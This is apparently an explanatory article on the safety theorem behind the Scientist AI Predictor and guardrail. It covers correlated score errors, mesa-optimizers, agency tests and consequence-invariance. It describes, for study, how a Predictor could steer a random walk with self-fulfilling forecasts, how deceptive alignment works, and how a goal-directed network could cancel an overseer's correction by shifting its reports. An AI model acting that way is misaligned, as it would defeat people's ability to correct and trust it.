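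The theorem also leaves open whether the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect Predictor. Suppose each of 10,000 answers raises the log odds of *H* by 0.001, too little for the guardrail to block it. If the increases add up, the odds of *H* rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence of answers as a separate assumption. For readers who doubt that *C* is small, they offer the weaker result that the system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and this assumption holds.

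### What the theorem covers if the score is flawed

The 2026 paper considers the objection that training might produce an optimizer inside the Predictor. It argues that the cause of the errors does not matter. At zero loss there are no errors, and above zero loss an internal optimizer can cause *H* only through the same rare pattern of underestimates that any other cause would have to produce. If the optimizer explained itself honestly, its plans would appear in the Explainer's statements, and if it did not, the mismatch would add to the loss.

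This is a strength, since nobody knows how a large inference network would work inside. It also means a badly wrong score may not affect the theorem. Suppose the score is too low for unfamiliar hypotheses, and the Predictor puts a drug's chance of being toxic at 9% instead of 26%. A few scattered errors like this could harm patients, but they would not make the Predictor dangerous as the theorem defines it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

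### When one flaw causes many errors

A flawed score is relevant to the theorem if it causes many related errors. The 2026 paper uses the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors might be. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

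But if one learned score contributes to all 10,000 decisions, the errors are not independent. The table compares the paper's figure with cases in which 1% of Predictors have a flawed score and the rest make no errors. Any particular error is about equally common in every row.

| Source of the errors | Share of Predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, each in 1% of Predictors | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
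| Flawed score that causes each error 99.9% of the time | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Flawed score that causes each error 99.99% of the time | 1 in 270 |
| Flawed score that always causes the error | 1 in 100 |

KataGo's blind spot shows that training can produce such a flaw without rewarding it. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups in many positions, though nothing in its training favoured this mistake. An adversary did have to steer games toward those positions, and in the chatbot example a manipulative chatbot could be the adversary.

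Bengio and colleagues correctly note that their 1% figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, because *R* is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, however their errors arise. But if those errors are correlated, there is much less reason to believe that *R* is tiny.

An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound for each band:

exp( *K*_train + *K*_init + log *N* − *d*Ψ )

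*d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how much each adds to the rarity of dangerous Predictors. *N* is the number of harmful patterns. The two *K* terms measure how far training and the initial random weights favour dangerous Predictors. The bound is tiny if *d*Ψ far exceeds the other terms.

In the simplest version, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in *d* dimensions, a small fraction of which matter for harm. Suppose that fraction is 1%, so that on average 1% of the squared error falls in those dimensions, and that a Predictor is dangerous if at least 2% of its squared error does. With a million dimensions, the paper's formula limits the share of dangerous Predictors to about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With 100 dimensions, the limit is 82%, which is almost no protection.

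The paper takes *d* to be close to the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. A real network has far fewer weights, so it cannot vary all its answers independently, and a score shared by many answers would make them even less independent. In the paper's formula, *K*_init would have to account for the difference and could cancel much of *d*Ψ.

This protection can fail because, according to the paper, *d*Ψ can "collapse" if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that hardly affect the loss. Slightly lowering the length penalty in the previous section was a change of this kind, since it hardly affected the loss but greatly shifted the odds between some hypotheses.

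Training might also create the correlation. A network with random weights has no useful score, and learning a single score for many queries is an efficient way to reduce the loss. Errors scattered before training could then become systematic, which might raise *C* without any signal about consequences.

Proponents have two good replies. First, a shared flaw may just as easily overstate harm, which would make the guardrail too strict. Second, an error that affects many training queries raises the average training loss. If the posterior gives a 10% chance of harm and the Predictor reports 1%, the excess log loss is about 0.14 nats. If this happens on 1% of training queries, it adds 0.0014 nats to the average loss, which is a clear signal over a long training run.

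Whether the second reply succeeds depends on which queries training includes. The paper requires safety-relevant queries to have at least a minimum total weight in the objective, but sets no minimum for each kind of query. If the total is 1%, and slow manipulation over many conversations accounts for one in ten thousand of those queries, the same error adds only 0.00000014 nats. Developers could give such queries more weight, but only if they thought of them in advance.

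### Other objections and proposed tests

Some critics argue that the guarantee is circular. It protects against real harm only if the system's model of the world is adequate, and checking that may be as hard as the original safety problem. The 2026 paper requires the system to consider at least one correct model, and defends this requirement by arguing that theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. It concedes that the data may not be enough for the posterior to reflect every hazard. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so it does not count hazards that the posterior misses.

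Another objection is that a system that only observes cannot learn what causes what. Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that it can learn from records of what others did and what followed, and can then estimate which new experiments would be most informative. The paper also rules out theories in which effects precede their causes. If several causal theories still fit, the correct posterior remains divided among them, so training could reach its optimum without settling which theory is right.

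Asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the unobserved statements would drift away from their ordinary meanings. A Predictor could then give a correct probability for a proposition other than the one the statement ordinarily expresses. The 2026 paper suggests testing for this by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether they are consistent with contradictions and entailments between statements.

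The paper also proposes ways to test the theorem's two numbers. Researchers could train many networks from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks in one group would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also check whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients, predicts which networks in a group are dangerous, because *C* may be large if it does.

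The first systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch and would not hold for a fine-tuned version of an existing language model. He still thinks fine-tuning is worth trying, as a cheaper way to test whether the method makes models more honest.

Researchers could test the correlated-error objection directly by training small networks from scratch on a problem whose posteriors can be calculated exactly. They could train a few hundred networks to about the same loss and record which harm queries each one underestimates. If two errors are independent and each occurs in 1% of the networks, one network in 10,000 should make both. A rate close to one in 100 would mean that the errors have a common source.

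## Whether a score for ranking hypotheses is a goal

A learned score that causes many related errors can look like a goal. An inference network that understates the toxicity of one drug after another may seem to be trying to keep drugs on the market, but it might only be ranking hypotheses by a score that is wrong in the same way each time. The difference matters because a network with a goal might work around attempts to correct it, unlike one with a wrong score. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is itself a goal, mostly because they define optimizers and goals differently.

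### The mesa-optimizer definition

The case for calling the score a goal starts from the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

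Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it selects by, which may differ from the base objective used in training. For example, a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with doors of another colour would show which. A network is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not elsewhere.

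An inference network that searched internally for the hypothesis with the highest learned score would closely fit this definition, and the score would be its mesa-objective. The earlier score, which ignored length because training compared only hypotheses of equal length, resembles the objective of the network that seeks red things. On this view, such a score is a misaligned inner objective.

Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, defended the definition on the podcast AXRP. He said that once a network selects from a large space by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. He prefers a definition based on internal structure because a network that pursues an objective and one that applies a collection of heuristics can't be told apart by their behaviour in training, but may behave very differently on new data.

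The definition fits a search for the highest-scoring hypothesis better than one that adds up its candidates' weights, as Bayes' rule requires. It is also unclear what the score should be aligned with, because the base objective, the training loss, rates a whole network, while the score rates single hypotheses. The natural standard is the true log posterior weight, but a score that differs from it can still give correct answers if the search's proposals compensate for the difference.

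Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A hypothesis ranker could be a system that searches without having a coherent objective.

They also argue that training favours search, because a search procedure is more compact than the long list of responses it can replace. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that training puts little pressure on a network to be compact. The network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and search uses some of it to evaluate candidates that are then discarded. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomized mazes. Sokoban may be another such task, since networks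 did learn to search there. Inference may be one too, if each new dataset can favour a different hypothesis.

Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. In the post, it means a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, while John Wentworth, whose views the post discusses, uses it to mean a general method of solving problems. A hypothesis ranker with one fixed score would search only in the first sense, because it couldn't take on a new objective.

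### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the mesa-optimizer definition. A selection process tries out candidates, gets a rating for each and outputs one, so trying a bad candidate does no harm. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world. Each of its decisions affects the result and the options that remain.

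The mesa-optimizer definition covers only selection. Demski points out that it leaves out plants, which achieve complicated things without any apparent search, and probably guided missiles, which may steer by formula. A chess program combines selection and control, because it selects among moves to control the game. Demski considers using selection this way the best method known for building a powerful controller.

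A search over hypotheses involves selection but not control. Examining hypothesis B doesn't make B any more likely to be true, and choosing B changes only the search's answer. Demski compares the distinction between selection and control to that between a map and the territory. We judge a search by how well it finds high-scoring options in its own model, and a controller by what happens in the world. A hypothesis ranker's model can be wrong, but the ranker doesn't use it to bring about an outcome. Some people reserve the word "agent" for systems that use an internal search to control something outside themselves. A hypothesis ranker does the search but not the controlling, so it isn't an agent in that sense.

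Selection and control are not always easy to separate. An efficient search has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and Demski counts this as control because every evaluation uses up computation. A network that had learned to choose its evaluations well would therefore exercise control, but only over its own computation. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Viewed from outside, a network influences the world if people act on its answers, whatever happens inside it.

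### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge draws a different distinction, between direct and amortized optimizers, in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does with tree search. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions and then applies it. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best solution, while the amortized one would learn the Bayesian posterior over solutions, given its training data.

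According to the post, amortized systems should be safer than direct optimizers because more computation brings them closer to the posterior, and their behaviour in new situations tends to stay near their past behaviour. A direct optimizer with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour.

An inference network is amortized by definition, but Conjecture's post acknowledges that a direct optimizer could form inside an amortized one if solving a problem directly is the best way to get its posterior right. An internal search over hypotheses would be an example. It would weaken the safety argument because extra computation at run time would go into finding higher-scoring hypotheses, which also selects for errors in the score. Still, the search would optimize an explanation, not an action, so it could end up far from the truth without pursuing any outcome.

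According to the post, powerful internal optimizers are hard to build in networks with a fixed number of steps and no recurrence. The Sokoban networks carry their state from move to move, which gave them more room for such an optimizer than a Predictor that answers in a single pass would have.

### Affordances and preferences

Fornasiere and colleagues define agency by three qualities, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They count a chess engine as goal-directed because it favours wins over losses, but not a classifier that learns by log likelihood, because its objective follows from observing data. They say a classifier does have a preference if its training gives one class double weight.

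In the drug example, the correct chance that the drug is toxic is 26%. If the training loss counted toxic cases double, the best answer would be 41%, because doubling the weight doubles the odds. A network trained with an unweighted loss could give the same answer if an error doubled the odds. The answer alone therefore can't show whether training built in a preference. Even the double weight only favours one kind of mistake over another. It raises the chance of toxicity that the network reports, but it doesn't give the network a preference about how many drugs are toxic.

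One critic of Scientist AI considers this line between predictors and agents too sharp. Suppose someone trains a network only to classify chess moves by quality. If people then play the move it rates highest, the network has become a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. Researchers have built chess programs in much this way, by training a network to predict an engine's evaluation of each move. Calling a system a classifier therefore doesn't make it harmless, because the classifier and the people who follow it can together pursue a goal.

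The goal in this case comes from asking which moves are good for winning. A hypothesis ranker is asked which explanation is true, and the answer usually doesn't depend on what people do with it. If the chess players decided to lose on purpose and always chose the lowest-rated move, the classifier would still rate moves the same way, whereas a system trying to win would reverse its ratings. Relabelling the outputs as moves gives them new effects, but it doesn't make the classifier choose its ratings to produce those effects.

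### What behavioural tests would find

Researchers have proposed several formal tests of agency, which can be applied to a hypothetical network that ranks hypotheses by a flawed score. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives its outputs as a function of its inputs, and an agent description gives a goal that it pursues, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds,

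P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities of the observed behaviour under all agent descriptions and all device descriptions, with each description weighted by its prior. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, and a thermostat is a borderline case. The policy network of AlphaGo is much easier to describe as trying to win at Go than by listing its weights, even when it plays without tree search. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test without being an optimizer in Hubinger's sense.

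An accurate inference network can be described briefly as a device that returns the posterior. If its score is flawed, the description may need only a small addition, such as that the network ignores length. An agent description would have to explain the errors better than this device description does. Suppose the network makes ten large errors about drugs, and all ten understate toxicity. Suppose also that a flawed score would err in either direction equally often, while a network that favoured drug sales would understate toxicity 95% of the time. If the agent description starts with a probability of 50%, the ten errors raise it to 99.8%. If five errors had gone in each direction, it would fall to about 0.02%.

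This calculation could wrongly identify a goal if the flawed score always errs in the same direction. For example, a score that penalizes length too heavily would understate toxicity in all ten cases if the toxic hypothesis were always the longer one. Researchers should therefore include drugs for which the toxic hypothesis is shorter. For those drugs, the flawed score would overstate toxicity, while a network that favoured sales would still understate it.

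*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures roughly how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a choice between two options, the highest possible value is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Every system perfectly pursues the trivial goal of doing whatever it does, so the paper allows goals defined over variables that exclude the system's own actions.

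The measure is always zero for variables that the system can't influence. A network's answer can't change whether hypothesis B is true, so however the network ranks B, it has no measurable goal about B's truth. But if regulators withdraw drugs that the network reports as toxic, we could predict an honest network's reports quite well by assuming that it aims to keep toxic drugs off the market. It would seem goal-directed, although it only reports what is probable. The paper describes plans to extend the measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states, which might show whether an internal score explains the answers better.

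*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mistake by testing whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice heads left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by heading right and 30% by heading left. If the mouse instead slipped three quarters of the time, these figures would swap, and a mouse that learned of the change would head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

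Suppose regulators began subsidizing the drugs that the network reports as toxic. An honest network and one with a flawed score would both give the same reports as before. A network that aimed to keep toxic drugs off the market would have to change its reports. This test therefore distinguishes a goal-directed network from the other two, provided the goal-directed network can detect the change.

A trained network with fixed weights may not be able to adapt if its outputs start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. They therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. For the same reason, they count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the fixed policy it produces.

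Finding that a fixed inference network is not an agent is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a network trained on rewards for drug sales might also be found not to be an agent. A more informative test is whether training would have produced a different network if the answers had different effects on the market. Training with log loss on a fixed dataset would have produced the same network. Changing the loss would have produced a different one, so the training process does have an aim, but only to reach a low loss.

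Developers could also test the fixed network by including in the query a description of what its answer will lead to. They could ask about the same drug twice, saying the first time that a high estimate will lead to a ban and the second time that it will lead to a subsidy. If these descriptions carry no evidence about the drug, the correct estimate is the same both times. A difference between the network's two estimates would be a warning sign, though it could also come from an ordinary error in handling unfamiliar wording.

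### Consequence-invariance

Scientist AI's designers rely on consequence-invariance to keep the Predictor from acquiring preferences about outcomes. Under this rule, training never favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have if deployed.

Bengio and colleagues express the requirement as a symmetry in their 2026 paper. They define a consequence shuffle, σ, as a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. One example is to invert a random subset of all future coin tosses. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

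*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every shuffle and every query for which both sides are defined. It must treat two futures alike if neither the past nor the prior distinguishes them.

The definition of consequence invariance also covers training. If σ*Q* is the Predictor that answers each query as *Q* answers the shuffled version of that query, a consequence-invariant objective gives *Q* and σ*Q* the same loss. A consequence-invariant training process is as likely to move from *Q* to another Predictor *Q*′ as from σ*Q* to σ*Q*′.

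The true posterior passes this test because it is a ratio of prior probabilities that the shuffle preserves, and because the training data lie in the unchanged past. A useless Predictor that assigns 50% to everything also passes. A Predictor in training will usually fail, because its errors are rarely symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require symmetry of the objective and the training process, but not of every Predictor produced during training. A flawed score can break the symmetry even when no preference is involved.

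The main example is a random walk, in which a number *z* moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and its announcement influences the step. As long as it announces something between 25% and 75%, the true probability equals the announced one, so it could steer *z* while making only accurate forecasts. To bring *z* to 5, for example, it could announce 75% whenever *z* is below 5 and 25% whenever *z* is above 5.

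Consequence-invariance rules this out. Exchanging left and right in all future steps and announcements is a shuffle, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

The steering Predictor outputs 75% at both *z* = 3 and *z* = −3. This breaks the symmetry, which would require 25% at *z* = −3.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. First, swapping left and right leaves 0 in place, so a Predictor could steer *z* toward 0 from both sides and still pass. Second, the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles turn the target event into other, mutually exclusive events that the system's queries can express. The paper does not analyse this.

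A variant of the example shows why the number of shuffles matters. If *z* moves around a ring and a random offset makes every position equally likely at the start, rotating the ring is also a shuffle. An invariant Predictor then can't steer toward any position, including 0. It is unclear how many such counterparts a real harm, such as the loss of human oversight, would have. The paper also describes the requirement as hard to test from outside and leaves open exactly how it relates to the informal rule against rewarding consequences.

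### When a ranking score becomes a preference

A ranking score becomes a preference about the world if it depends on the effects of the answers. Suppose a published forecast of a bank run affects whether the run happens. If the network outputs 98%, depositors panic and the true probability becomes 98%, but if it outputs 5%, the true probability is 5%. Both forecasts match the true probability, but the expected log loss is 0.10 nats for the first and 0.20 for the second. A score based on log loss after release would favour the 98% forecast, because the panic it causes makes the outcome easier to predict.

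To avoid this, Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking only hypothetical questions in training, such as how likely the run would be if the system announced 5%. They acknowledge that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. In the 2026 design, ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria, such as which one is safer.

Feeding deployment results back into training can create the same preference, even if no score inside the network represents those results. Suppose developers release two networks with equal training loss, then keep the one whose forecasts prove more accurate. They would tend to keep the one that gave the 98% forecast. Repeated over many rounds, this would select for networks that make the world predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out choosing among versions of the Predictor by their errors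 after deployment. Later observations can be used only as ordinary data in a future training run.

What the score ranks also matters. If it ranks plans by their chance of success, people who follow the top-ranked plan are pursuing whatever goal the query specified. The goal is less obvious when the score ranks experiments. In the drug example, a patient trial that settled whether A or B is right would provide 0.86 bits of information on average, while a laboratory test that is right 70% of the time would provide 0.10 bits. A score that counted only information would rank the trial first even if the trial poisoned the patients.

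Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose tool calls, such as database searches, if it defines success as improving the training objective rather than affecting the world. A component using only that criterion could still choose the trial, so the explicit safety checks around the Predictor would have to block it.

If none of these conditions holds, a flawed score makes the network wrong but doesn't make it prefer any outcome or give it a reason to deceive its developers. Hubinger's main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. This strategy makes sense only if the objective extends beyond the current query. Keeping the same score for later queries does not help the network find a higher-scoring explanation of the current data.

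A critic of Scientist AI argues that something equivalent to a persistent goal could arise wherever the system's world model fails to match reality. A persistent error can have a persistent effect, and if nobody notices it, it may do as much harm as a goal would. But an error should be easier to correct than a goal. Suppose the network's score for hypothesis B is 2 bits too low, so it reports 9% for B instead of 28%. Regulators who discover the error can add 2 bits to the reported log-odds and recover the right answer. If the network instead had the goal of keeping the drug on the market and learned of the correction, it could lower its report by another 2 bits to cancel it.
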